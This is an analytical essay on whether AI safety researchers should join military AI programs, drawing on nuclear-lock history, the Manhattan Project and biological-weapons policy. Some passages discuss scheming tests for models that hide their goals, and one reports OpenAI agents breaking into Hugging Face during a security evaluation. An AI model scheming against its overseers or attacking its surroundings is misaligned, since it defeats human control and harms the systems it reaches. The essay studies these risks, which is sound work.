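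A month later Kennedy ordered locks for all the nuclear weapons assigned to NATO, in the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962). His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had told him that this could be finished by August 1964 and that the weapons could stay just as ready as before, because the American custodian on site could hold the code if necessary. But many of the smaller weapons still had no lock in 1974, when two NATO members, probably Greece and Turkey, fought each other. By September 1966 the United States had about 7,000 warheads in NATO Europe, twice as many as five years earlier, according to the National Security Archive's *Are the British More Open about Nuclear History than the U.S.?* (2015).

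It is hard to say how much of this growth the locks caused. Gilpatric also argued that the United States had already sold its allies the missiles and aircraft, and that the Soviet forces facing them had nuclear weapons. Those pressures might have ended the pause anyway. But the order of events is worrying, because the National Security Archive describes Kennedy as halting the shipments only until plans for the locks were under way. The shipments therefore resumed on the basis of a plan, years before many of the warheads were any safer.

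The locks may still have been worth it. Suppose stationing a warhead in Europe did no harm unless something went wrong, so that *g* was zero. Doubling the number of warheads would then cancel the benefit only if the locks cut the risk per warhead by half or less. A good lock probably cut the risk by more than half, but some weapons didn't have one.

### What if militaries use unreliable systems anyway?

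The argument so far depends on faults making militaries less willing to use a system. If commanders will use a faulty system regardless, *N* stays the same and safety work simply reduces harm.

The AI Now Institute thinks that militaries already use AI without evidence that it is fit for purpose. Its main examples are Lavender and Gospel, AI systems that selected targets in Gaza, allegedly with no oversight or validation. In the United States, the Department of War's January strategy tells officials to remove obstacles in testing, and it also rewards use directly. Officials must base future funding mainly on measures of each AI system's use and its effect on missions. Exercises that don't meaningfully include AI face a budget review. These rules give program managers good reason to spread a system that only partly works.

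Lushenko's work on trust provides mixed evidence. Better specifications should increase trust in military AI and therefore its use, but officers can approve systems without trusting them.

Supporters of engagement tend to make two claims that are in tension. AE Studio argued that a military can't field a system with hidden objectives, while the forum reply assumed that the Pentagon would go ahead either way. The worry about wider use is serious if AE Studio is right about a particular system, because alignment research may then be what allows the military to field it. If the reply is right, the worry mostly disappears, but so does much of the reason to expect the Pentagon to wait for the research.

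Making military AI more reliable probably makes its use more likely for some systems but not others. The Pentagon gave chatbots to over a million people within months, so better reliability would probably not add many users. An autonomous weapon that has to pass a senior review is more likely to go unused until someone makes it dependable. Researchers can therefore get some idea of whether their work would increase a system's use by checking whether the military already uses it.

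### Fixing faults and finding them

Research that makes a system more reliable lowers its true failure rate, *p*, while research that shows when the system fails at first changes only commanders' estimates of *p*. Commanders decide how often to use a system based on their estimates, but the harm depends on the true rate.

Suppose commanders would use a drone 100 times if they thought it failed 2% of the time, 40 times if they thought 10%, and 20 times if they thought 30%. The true rate is 10%, so with the original values of *h* and *g* each use does 2.0 units of harm. If commanders believe a manufacturer's claim of 2%, they use the drone 100 times and do 200 units of harm. An accurate test would cut that to 40 uses and 80 units. But if they had believed the rate was 30%, the same test would double the harm from 40 units to 80. If engineers then reduced the true rate to 2%, commanders would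 go back to 100 uses and do 120 units of harm, more than the 80 they did when they knew the rate was 10%.

Testing therefore does the most good where commanders trust a system too much. That may be common, given the executives who thought Pentagon contracts sometimes went to the firms with the best marketing. A bad result can also help people outside the military who want a moratorium on military AI. The AI Now Institute thinks the lack of evidence for military AI already supports one, and a clear test failure would strengthen that case.

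Research that makes military AI more reliable is hard to separate in practice from research that finds its faults. Engineers can use a list of faults to repair a system, and officials can use the same list to justify canceling it. *AI Forge*, a DARPA program's research agenda, calls for both models that reliably follow their operators' intent and tests that probe for deception and estimate the risk of rare catastrophes. It warns that automated explanations of a model's behavior could be fluent but false and lead people to trust the model too much, which would increase its use without making failure any less likely.

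Some AI systems keep learning from new data after the military fields them, which gives an enemy a way to corrupt them slowly. In the agenda, DARPA has already decided to go ahead with such systems. It takes the position that their benefits outweigh the risks, and asks researchers to make them secure.

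## Does the presence of safety researchers legitimize weapons work or speed up arms races?

A researcher who makes one drone safer could still do harm by making weapons work look respectable or by giving a rival country a reason to hurry. If either effect outweighs the safety gain, the fourth premise of the case for engagement is false.

### Legitimization and ethics-washing

Safety researchers would legitimize weapons work if their visible participation made it more acceptable to others. *Organizational Legitimacy* (Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues, 2016) defines an organization's legitimacy as its perceived appropriateness to a social system, in terms of rules, values, norms and definitions. Because legitimacy depends on what an audience thinks, it can grow even when everyone is sincere. If a respected alignment researcher joins a targeting program, makes it safer and has the power to stop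 it, colleagues may still conclude that targeting is normal work for people like them.

Ethics-washing means using ethical principles or experts to improve a reputation without changing practice. Ethics then becomes "a reputational asset rather than a binding constraint" (*Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, 2026). *How Can We Know if You are Serious?* (Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade, 2025) gives the example of a council that Google announced in March 2019 to advise it on its AI principles. The members were unpaid outsiders who would meet four times a year, and Google's developers were free to ignore their advice. Google dissolved the council after nine days.

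Biddle and colleagues point out that an ethics office can be full of well-meaning people and still have no power. Their test is whether the office controls something that other units need, so that removing it would significantly disrupt the organization. A safety team would pass if a weapons program couldn't field anything without the team's approval, and fail if the team only wrote recommendations.

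Either problem can occur without the other. The researcher with the power to stop the targeting program legitimizes it without any ethics-washing, while a contractor whose principles nobody believes is ethics-washing without gaining legitimacy. The evidence also comes from different places. For legitimization, it has to come from the audience:

| Audience | What legitimization would change | Evidence that would show it |
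|---|---|---|
| Recruits | More people take military AI jobs | Acceptances rise after respected researchers join, but not at similar programs without them |
| Legislators | They fund weapons they would have questioned | They cite the researchers in hearings as a reason |
| The public | More people support a weapon | Support is higher among people told that safety researchers worked on it |
| Rival states | They treat the weapon as normal and build their own | Their internal or official documents mention the researchers |

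Ethics-washing targets the same audiences, but detecting it requires inside knowledge of whether the principles ever stopped an organization's leaders from doing something they wanted to do. When the Pentagon adopted AI principles in 2020, the anthropologist Lucy Suchman worried that they were "a bit of an ethics-washing project" (The Washington Times, 2020). Kamminga (2022) replied to such criticism in *More Than a Bicycle Brake on a Missile* that a public commitment arguably forces the Pentagon to account for any gap between its principles and practice.

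### Do audiences respond to safety researchers?

Public support for autonomous weapons rises when researchers present the weapons as more necessary, according to Duck of Minerva's *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016). *Algorithmic Aversion*, a large survey experiment with Americans, found that attitudes depend significantly on whether people believe the weapons make more errors than human-operated systems. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons* describes a similar experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. People in all four countries responded similarly to information about the risk of hitting the wrong target.

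A safety researcher who vouches for a weapon's accuracy could therefore increase support for it if people believe the researcher, but they may not. Olson (2026) writes in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* that few people really trust the AI industry or the safety advocates from deep inside it. None of these experiments tested how people react when they learn that safety researchers helped build a weapon, though such a test would be inexpensive and would resolve more than further argument.

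Safety researchers who vouch for a weapon's accuracy could also change what people argue about. Deephouse and colleagues cite a distinction between complaints that an organization does its job badly and complaints that the job should not exist. A report that a drone now misidentifies fewer people addresses only the first kind. But if the report dominates the debate, people may discuss the drone's error rate instead of objections to the drone itself.

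The best evidence that safety researchers' involvement could influence legislators comes from people who favor engagement. Pistillo and Stix (2025), who work with Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception, cite a national commission's view that Congress will not fund AI it considers unreliable. In *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security*, they call reliability and human control a "gateway" to wider military adoption. If they are right, a respected safety group's approval could help a weapons program a lot. That shows that weapons programs have an incentive to seek approval, but not that any legislator has changed a vote because of it.

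A reputation for safety may also help a company sell to the government. Anthropic's CEO, Amodei (2026), wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the company was the first frontier AI developer to put its models on the government's classified networks. ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW* quotes a Chinese research firm that called Anthropic's safety-first principle a "commercial moat," especially effective in business and government markets. However, the military may have chosen Anthropic's models on their merits rather than because of the company's reputation for safety.

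Sincere warnings about AI can legitimize policies that the people giving them oppose. Takshashila Institution's *The Non-Proliferation Trap* (2026) argues that Anthropic helped persuade people that advanced AI was powerful enough to need controls like those on nuclear weapons. The US government then used the same logic to argue that it could not leave such a technology to a private company. On this account, Anthropic's safety arguments strengthened the government's case against Anthropic's own limits on military use.

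### The safety co-option charge

Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, was a safety engineer at OpenAI from late 2020 to mid-2021 and also knows the older discipline of engineering systems that could kill people. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) accuse AI companies and AI safety organizations of "safety revisionism," which means replacing strict engineering standards with vaguer methods that have the same names. They think this helps militaries adopt AI too quickly.

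Their standard comes from Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found modern risk analysis. Starr gave technical experts the job of estimating how likely a system is to harm people, and democratic institutions the job of deciding how much harm is acceptable. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Engineers can check a particular system against such a limit. On one common scale, a safety function at the top level may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed.

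Khlaaf and Myers West give several examples of terms that have changed meaning:

- A safety case is traditionally a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific environment. They object that AI companies use the term for claims such as a model "not causing large-scale catastrophe," with no number attached and no definition of catastrophe.
- Red-teaming in computer security means staging a realistic attack to see whether an organization notices and responds. In AI it usually means trying to get harmful outputs from a model and then patching its safeguards, without first fixing the setting in which those outputs would matter.
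- Evaluation has come to mean scores on general tasks. Aviation regulators approve a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, and there is no test for vehicles in general.

They also think alignment is too narrow to count as safety, because a safety engineer must prevent even harm that a system's users intend.

Their main American example is Task Force Lima, which the Pentagon created to work out how to evaluate generative AI. They complain that it evaluated general capabilities instead of building on established military practice, and that it ended with a new office for rapid experimentation. They criticize Britain's AI Security Institute for a similar approach. They write that Israeli forces in Gaza used AI to transcribe and translate intercepted messages despite evidence that such models were inaccurate in Arabic. Another algorithm estimated how many civilians were in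 an area from cell tower data, without allowing for dead batteries or for children who had no phone.

Khlaaf has continued this work with Airwars in the AI Now Institute's *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain with Airwars* (2026). She told Democracy Now! in *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain* (2026) that militaries chain together algorithms that each have their own flaws, and that people tend to accept the recommendations without checking them. Errors can compound across such a chain. If four steps are each right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, the whole chain is right only about 81% of the time.

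### Has AI safety displaced stricter standards?

Khlaaf and Myers West argue convincingly that the methods differ, and that a model can do well on an AI company's tests without meeting the older standards. They have less evidence that the new methods have replaced the old ones in the US military. Task Force Lima is an example of officials choosing a looser approach, but they don't identify an American weapon for which an AI safety evaluation replaced the military's safety standard.

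The evidence that safety researchers caused the decline is even weaker. The Gaza examples show a military using poorly tested systems, which militaries also did before anyone studied alignment. In the United States, Hegseth ordered the removal of obstacles in testing. He gave speed as the reason and didn't need a redefinition of safety to issue the order.

Pistillo and Stix's advice is also a clear counterexample. They study scheming, in which a model pursues goals its developers or users did not intend while hiding its goals or abilities. They propose adding tests for scheming to the Pentagon's existing stages of testing. Officials would write down the results they expect, test the model in a controlled setting, and then repeat the tests in realistic conditions, starting with low stakes. A model that behaved worryingly would go back for more inspection. A company with a prototype contract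 would get a production contract only after its model met the agreed standard. Browne and Bailey similarly add alignment to traditional measures of performance rather than replacing them.

But the criticism still partly applies to this advice. Pistillo and Stix acknowledge that no known evaluation can guarantee that a model is reliable. Their tests can reveal bad behavior but can't rule it out. They also let each agency decide what result is good enough, whereas Starr would have wanted public institutions to set the limit. An official who treats a scheming test that finds nothing as proof of safety would make the mistake Khlaaf fears.

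Khlaaf and Myers West, however, are too quick to treat a model undermining its own safeguards as speculative. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. According to the AI Now Institute, Khlaaf responded that "ordinary security engineering" would have stopped them well before they reached the company's data. She may be right, but engineers need to know that a model might attack its surroundings before they can plan for it, and alignment researchers study that risk.

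Khlaaf and Myers West want military AI to meet demanding standards and comply with the laws of war, so their paper is also not an argument against all safety work on weapons. A weapon that passed a traditional safety case might gain more legitimacy than one endorsed by an AI company, because the approval would mean more. A pacifist therefore has reason to worry about both kinds of approval. An alignment researcher who accepts the co-option criticism could respond by learning safety engineering instead of avoiding defense work.

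### The arms-race argument

The argument that researchers contribute to arms races has three steps:

1. When safety researchers visibly join military AI programs, they signal that their country is committed to using AI in war.
2. Rival governments notice the signal and speed up their own programs.
3. Both sides reduce testing and other safety margins to keep up.

The third step is plausible no matter what starts the race. Kamminga complained in 2022 that fear of military defeat was crowding out ethics in defense planning, and Hegseth's willingness to accept "imperfect alignment" for speed fits the same pattern. Khlaaf and Myers West dispute the comparison with the nuclear arms race, partly because AI supports weapons but isn't itself a weapon. They think a country that rushes insecure AI into the field may end up weaker than its rival.

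The first two steps are harder to defend. A rival could read the arrival of safety researchers as a sign that a military is about to field AI widely, or that it is being careful. The researchers are also a small part of what a rival sees. *The Business of Military AI* (Ayoub, 2026) describes Pentagon spending of tens of billions of dollars on new technologies. Twenty safety researchers costing $500,000 each would cost $10 million a year, or 0.1% of even $10 billion. A rival might still learn something if several leading experts on deceptive AI suddenly stopped publishing, but it would learn much more from contracts, budgets and deployed weapons.

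Two Chinese responses focus on the speed and extent of American military AI use. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai infers American determination from the January strategy's repeated emphasis on speed, execution and scale. Dawn's *China warns US AI military use can create 'Terminator' world* (2026) reports that China warned in March 2026 that excessive military use of AI could lead to a world like the one in the *Terminator* films. China objected to "unrestricted application," not to safety staff.

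Chinese observers pay attention to companies known for safety. Atlantic Council's *Chinese narratives around Anthropic highlight contradictions for the US* surveyed articles about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Many commentators concluded that a company can decide whether to join defense programs but cannot control how the military uses its technology. Several also thought Anthropic had brought the dispute on itself by promoting AI as a matter of national security. The commentators were reacting to what the company and its chief executive had said and done, and their articles were partly propaganda for a Chinese audience. The articles don't show what China's military planners believe. There is also no good public evidence that any government has sped up a weapons program because safety researchers joined a rival's program.

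What researchers say may therefore matter more than where they work. Someone who never takes military money but tells legislators that their country must win an AI race gives them a reason to hurry, whereas a tester who quietly finds faults in a military drone gives them no such reason.

In ChinaTalk, Pei-Shiue Hsieh, an analyst at a Taiwanese defense institute, defends engagement against the arms-race objection by asking whether the world would be safer if Silicon Valley abandoned defense work and China did not. Hsieh compares this to a missile treaty that restricted the United States while China, which was not a party, built up its own missiles. The comparison assumes that refusals would severely slow the US military, which is unlikely when other people and companies are ready to step in. But if a few researchers are so easily replaced that their leaving would not slow the Pentagon, their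 joining probably would not alarm Beijing either.

### What abstention might cost

If careful researchers stay away, other people will decide what "safety" means in military AI. The US government's 2025 AI Action Plan told the Pentagon and other agencies to revise their responsible AI guidance, so someone was going to write the new definitions. The co-option paper strengthens this argument, since vague standards do the most damage when nobody competent objects to them. But researchers can object without joining, as Pistillo and Stix did by publishing their advice openly and Khlaaf does by criticizing military AI from an independent institute. Having a researcher inside helps mainly when that person can see test results or block an approval.

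Researchers might also help rivals trust each other through confidence-building measures, which make each side's behavior more predictable. For example, rivals could agree on how to test whether a weapon obeys a stop command. The European Policy Centre's *The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic for opposing killer robots. Europe must respond* notes that promises of human control matter only if countries trust their adversaries to keep them too, and argues that nobody will now trust the American promise. Technical contact between rivals could make such promises easier to check, though it can't replace political commitment.

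Alignment researchers have people in China to talk to. ChinaTalk cites a 2025 article in the Communist Party's official newspaper in which a Chinese professor, Zhu Qichao, asked who is responsible when an AI weapon makes a bad decision. ChinaTalk takes the article's publication as a sign that Beijing has not settled the question. Chinese and American researchers also worked together on the Singapore Consensus, but as contributors to civilian research. It is hard to find a case in which contact between alignment researchers changed how rival militaries build or use AI. Working for one of those militaries could even make such contact harder, because US clearance holders must report some kinds of foreign contact and cannot discuss the classified systems they know best.

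## What did Manhattan Project scientists achieve by staying, protesting or leaving?

In the Manhattan Project, the United States secretly built the first atomic bombs with British help. Many of the project's senior scientists joined because they feared that Germany would get the bomb first. By late 1944 that fear had mostly gone, but the work continued. One physicist left, dozens of other scientists protested while staying on the project, and four sat on a panel that advised the government on how to use the bomb.

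### Leaving

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in Britain, had agonized about the bomb since 1939. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview*, he recalls asking his old professor in Poland for advice, but the professor would say only that he wouldn't work on it himself. Germany then overran Poland within weeks, and Rotblat decided that the Allies needed a bomb to deter Hitler from using one. He arrived in January 1944 at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the weapon.

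*Rotblat Account*, an extract from a 1985 essay by Joseph Rotblat, describes a dinner in March 1944 with General Leslie Groves, the army officer who ran the project. Groves said that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then doing much of the fighting against Germany. The physicist Niels Bohr also warned Rotblat about a nuclear arms race between East and West. In October 1944 Rotblat heard that the Germans were not working on a bomb, and he asked to leave. He told an interviewer that this news was what finally decided him.

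Rotblat also wondered why others stayed. Most often they cited curiosity about whether the calculations would prove correct. Some expected the bomb to save American lives in the war with Japan. Others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought the scientists who gave these reasons were a minority with a social conscience, and that most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work. He learned these reasons in conversations before he announced his departure and long after it, because he was under orders not to discuss the subject in between.

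Those orders came from the project's security staff. They had a thick file of allegations that Rotblat planned to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. He had broken a rule by meeting someone in Santa Fe, but he could show that the agents had made up much of the rest. The intelligence chief admitted that the file was worthless but still insisted that Rotblat hide his reasons for leaving. According to The New York Review of Books, officials threatened to arrest him if he told his colleagues. He told them instead that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

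Rotblat's departure did not noticeably slow the project, and his silence kept it from influencing anyone else. Robert Wilson, who led a physics division at Los Alamos, might have been receptive, since he had a pacifist background and had organized meetings about what the bomb would do to civilization. *Thoughts on Making the Bomb* (Lamperti, 2012) quotes him decades later, regretting that he had not left when Germany fell and wondering why none of the hundreds of scientists there had. Wilson didn't know that Rotblat had left for that reason.

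Leaving did change Rotblat's own life. He moved into medical physics and helped found the Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957 and brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War. He shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with the Pugwash organization.

### Protesting from inside

On June 1, 1945, the Interim Committee, which advised Secretary of War Henry Stimson, concluded that the United States should bomb Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Arthur Compton, the physicist who directed the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, told the staff there. A committee of seven at the laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, finished a reply by June 11.

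Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) argued in *The Franck Report* that other countries knew the basic physics, so secrecy would protect America's lead for only a few years. A larger stockpile would not bring safety either, because a rival afraid of being outgunned might strike first. They concluded that safety depended on international control, which required trust, and that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy that trust. They proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of all the United Nations, in a desert or on a barren island. The United States might still use it on Japan afterward if the United Nations and the American public approved.

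The Franck Report also argued that if international control was hopeless, the United States should delay even a demonstration, because rivals would hurry once they knew that a bomb could work. The committee expected other countries to need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

Franck took the report to Washington the next day. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), an aide falsely told him that Stimson was away, so he left it with an assistant. Compton attached a note complaining that Franck's committee had ignored the lives the bomb might save. But *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr, 2005) notes that Compton also urged Stimson to study the report, and that an assistant summarized its arguments for Stimson on June 26.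 Stimson may never have read the report, but he probably knew its arguments. The Interim Committee had already reaffirmed its advice by June 26.

Leo Szilard, one of the seven, then tried to reach President Truman with a petition. In 1939 he had written the letter, signed by Albert Einstein, that encouraged the United States to start work on a bomb. His first draft of the petition, reproduced in *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*, asked Truman not to use atomic bombs at all in that phase of the war. It got 59 signatures in Chicago, and he softened it to attract more. The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), is dated July 17, the day after the first nuclear test. It asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published its surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Seventy people in Chicago signed, including Szilard, and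 67 signed at Oak Ridge, the project's site in Tennessee, where the military soon stopped the petition from circulating.

According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016), Szilard gave the petition to Compton, who passed it to an army officer, who passed it to Groves. Groves did not send it to Stimson's office until August, where an assistant filed it as secret, and Truman never saw it.

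Groves had already written to Winston Churchill's science adviser on July 4, looking for evidence against Szilard, but found nothing he could use. The junior signers had less protection. Lists in the petition's file sort them into "Important" and "Not Important," and often give the date their employment ended. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, infers that officials used the lists to retaliate. Few signers stayed in weapons work, though some left because they objected to it.

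Compton also had his staff polled that July. The chemist Farrington Daniels counted 150 votes, from about two-thirds of the academic staff he polled, and reported the results in Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*:

| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way is militarily most effective | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then another chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
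| Give a demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then another chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but don't use it militarily | 16 | 11% |
| Keep it secret and don't use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

Almost three-quarters of the scientists polled wanted a demonstration and then another chance for Japan to surrender. But the poll did not explain what a "military demonstration in Japan" was. If it meant an explosion over empty land, 85% opposed attacking Japan without a harmless demonstration first. If it meant an attack on a naval base, 61% were willing to bomb a target there right away. Officials who had already decided to use the bomb could find support in these numbers.

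### Advising on the decision

Compton, Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, had a formal role in the decision as the scientific panel advising the Interim Committee. In *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, June 16, 1945), they reported that their fellow scientists disagreed about how to use the bomb. The panel could think of no technical demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use." They added that scientists had no special competence in the political and military problems the bomb raised.

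The panel had the access that the protesters lacked, but it mostly endorsed what the committee had already decided. Its one other recommendation was to tell Britain, the Soviet Union, France and China about the bomb before using it and to invite their ideas on cooperation. On June 21 the Interim Committee advised Truman to inform Stalin at their coming conference. At the conference, Truman told Stalin only that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force, and did not invite him to cooperate.

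It is unclear whether the panel could have changed the outcome by objecting. Ralph Bard, the under secretary of the Navy, proposed warning Japan on June 27, without success. Burr describes how historians disagree about Truman's role. Robert Norris thinks Truman chose not to override existing plans, while Gar Alperovitz and Martin Sherwin think he made a real decision. If Norris is right, the panel's four physicists might have failed too had they dissented. But they would have been harder to ignore than a petition, because the government had asked for their opinion.

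Oppenheimer also weakened the protest. When the physicist Edward Teller brought Szilard's petition to Los Alamos, Oppenheimer talked him out of circulating it, arguing that scientists knew too little to apply political pressure. This is the account of Teller, who later fell out with Oppenheimer. But Lamperti describes similar behavior at Wilson's meetings, where Oppenheimer argued that the work should continue after Germany's defeat because the world needed to see how dangerous the bomb was. Wilson accepted this argument, so this is a fairly clear case of legitimization.

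### Civilian control of atomic energy

The protesters did much better after the war, when they could speak in public. In October 1945 Truman backed the May-Johnson bill, a War Department draft that would have given the military a large say over atomic research. According to *The Manhattan Project*, an online history, Lawrence, Fermi and Oppenheimer found the bill acceptable, though Oppenheimer had misgivings. Many scientists in Chicago and Oak Ridge opposed it.

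They organized, recruited a law professor and lobbied Congress. In November some of them founded the Federation of Atomic Scientists (FAS). FAS's *Our History* says the group was instrumental in what followed. That is FAS's account of itself, but *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* also says that the scientists' movement particularly pushed the argument that defeated the bill. Truman withdrew his support, and Senator Brien McMahon introduced a replacement. Groves objected to it, partly because it took atomic weapons out of military custody. On August 1, 1946, Truman signed the McMahon Act, which put a civilian Atomic Energy Commission in charge.

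The Franck Report was part of this campaign. *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes how Eugene Rabinowitch, who had written most of the report, asked the government in January 1946 to declassify it. An officer handling the request thought the scientists wanted to show that they had recognized the bomb's political problems before Hiroshima. The censors cut several passages with no technical content. One expressed the fear that a surprise attack would make other countries see the United States as, apparently, "a nascent Germany."

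The scientists had changed who controlled the weapons, but the new commission kept building them. The scientists did not get international control, which the Franck committee had cared about most. Oppenheimer did much of the work on an official American plan for it in 1946, but the United States and the Soviet Union never reached an agreement.

### The hydrogen bomb and Oppenheimer's clearance

After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, the Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee of scientists about developing a hydrogen bomb, which could be far more powerful than the bombs dropped on Japan. Oppenheimer chaired the committee, and Fermi and the physicist Isidor Rabi were members. Those present at its meeting on October 29 and 30 unanimously advised against an all-out effort to develop the hydrogen bomb (General Advisory Committee, 1949).

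The majority of the General Advisory Committee thought the United States should never build the hydrogen bomb because its extreme dangers to mankind outweighed any military advantage (Oppenheimer, 1949, *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb*). Fermi and Rabi called it "an evil thing considered in any light" and wanted the United States to invite other nations to join a pledge not to develop it. They argued that the pledge could work even without inspectors because other countries could detect a test. They also argued that if the Soviet Union built the weapon anyway, the United States could retaliate with its existing atomic bombs.

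Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to go ahead in January 1950, despite the advisers' opposition. They had a far better opportunity to influence the decision than the scientists had in 1945, because they were unanimous, the government had asked for their advice, and nobody had yet built the weapon. *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, written in the 1970s after the government declassified their report, concludes that they were basically right.

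The advice later counted against Oppenheimer in 1954, when a board held a hearing on whether he should keep his security clearance. Most of the charges concerned his left-wing connections before the war and his past dealings with security officers, but one was his lack of enthusiasm for the hydrogen bomb. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* prints part of his cross-examination, in which a lawyer read the majority's advice that the weapon should never be produced. Oppenheimer admitted that the majority had opposed the whole program, not just a rushed version. Rabi testified that if the government didn't want Oppenheimer's advice, it could simply stop consulting him. The board voted two to one against Oppenheimer, and he lost his clearance. The US government voided the decision in 2022, long after his death.

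### Did taking part earn later influence?

People who favor engagement can argue that scientists had a say after 1945 only because they had built the bomb. This is partly true, since Oppenheimer and Fermi sat on both the 1945 panel and the 1949 committee, and the public listened to the campaigners of 1946 partly because they had worked on the project.

But scientists did not have to support the use of the bomb, or even build it, to earn that standing. Glenn Seaborg signed the Franck Report and was still on the General Advisory Committee in 1949. Rabi turned down the post of associate director at Los Alamos because he thought radar mattered more to winning the war and disliked the idea of an atomic bomb. He only consulted there, but later served on the same committee. Both men were eminent and had done other valuable war work, which probably protected them. Signing a petition was riskier for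 a junior chemist in Chicago.

Scientists' standing with the government did not win them the argument over the hydrogen bomb in 1949, and the government could take that standing away, as it did with Oppenheimer in 1954. Scientists who stay quiet now to have influence later may therefore not get it. Access can still be worth having, since scientific advisers helped to limit some weapons in later decades.

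The opposing claim is that momentum and secrecy made dissent useless when it mattered. The evidence on secrecy is strong. Rotblat couldn't explain why he was leaving, and many workers didn't know they were making a bomb, so they couldn't sign a petition about it. Groves controlled how the petition reached Washington. The scientists won their one clear victory in a public debate, which Congress settled.

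It is harder to judge whether the project had too much momentum for scientists to stop it. Groves told Truman in April 1945 that Japan had always been the expected target, and the Interim Committee had made its recommendation before the Franck committee began writing, so protests in June and July came very late. But in October 1944, when Rotblat decided to leave, Los Alamos was still struggling with the design of its plutonium bomb. If ten leading physicists had left with him, that bomb might not have been ready before the war ended, although the uranium bomb, which had a simpler design, might still have been. No group tried this, so the history shows that one silent resignation and several late protests failed, but it doesn't show that an early joint refusal would have failed too.

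The Manhattan Project is also an unusual case. It took place during a world war, and the government could censor the scientists' mail and threaten them with arrest. Most alignment researchers today can resign and say why, and some have left AI companies publicly. The dissenters of 1945 were arguing about how to use a bomb that worked, while an alignment researcher in a weapons program would mostly be trying to prevent failures. That job is much closer to the work of the engineers who proposed coded locks for nuclear weapons around 1960.

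## When have scientist advisers helped to end or limit a weapons program?

The two strongest cases for inside influence, meaning change brought about by an institution's employees or advisers, both date from Richard Nixon's presidency. In November 1969 he ended the American biological weapons program, and in 1972 he signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that limited defenses against nuclear missiles. Scientists with security clearances had argued for both decisions. It is harder to tell how much they influenced them, partly because much of the evidence comes from the scientists themselves and their admirers.

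### A summer job at the arms control agency

In the summer of 1963, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson consulted for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which assigned him to work on nuclear weapons in Europe. He says in Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons* that he knew nothing about the subject and asked to study chemical and biological weapons instead. On a tour of Fort Detrick, the Army's biological research center in Maryland, he noticed a seven-story building with fake windows. The colonel showing him around said the Army made anthrax spores there because they would be cheaper than nuclear weapons.

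Meselson thought the low price of biological weapons was a reason for the United States not to develop them. The United States could afford nuclear weapons and most countries couldn't, so it had nothing to gain from inventing a cheap way to kill a city's population. Germs were also of little use on a battlefield, since victims take a day or more to fall ill.

Matthew Meselson's classified report had almost no effect. The physicists Primack and von Hippel (1974), in *Matthew Meselson and the United States Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare*, write that the agency seems to have filed it away and forgotten it. Meselson had used secret information to give the report more authority, but he later thought this might have reduced its influence by limiting who could read it.

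Next he tried public pressure. In a letter to the chemist Paul Doty, Meselson (1966) outlined a plan to get prominent people to sign a petition, then gather signatures widely and tell the press. The petition asked President Johnson to review the policy on chemical and biological weapons, to promise not to use them first, and to stop using tear gas and crop-killing chemicals in Vietnam. More than 5,000 scientists had signed by February 1967, including 17 Nobel laureates. Johnson's science adviser told him that the petition was not just a disguised attack on the war, but recommended only a polite acknowledgment at first. Johnson seems to have ignored the petition.

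### Nixon's decision

An Army accident then helped the critics more than their own efforts had. In March 1968, nerve gas drifted from a test site in Utah and killed more than 6,000 sheep, some of them 45 miles away. The Army took fourteen months to admit everything. By February 1969, both CBS and NBC had shown documentaries on chemical and biological weapons.

Nixon had just taken office, and the program had grown under his Democratic predecessors, so he could end it without admitting a mistake. His national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, was a friend of Meselson's from Harvard. When they ran into each other at Boston's airport, Kissinger asked what he should do about Meselson's "thing," and Meselson offered to write him some papers.

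In April 1969 Meselson briefed the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in a closed session. Nixon ordered a review of the policy in June, and that summer a Senate committee voted to remove all funds for developing offensive chemical and biological weapons. On November 25 Nixon renounced all biological weapons and the first use of lethal and incapacitating chemicals.

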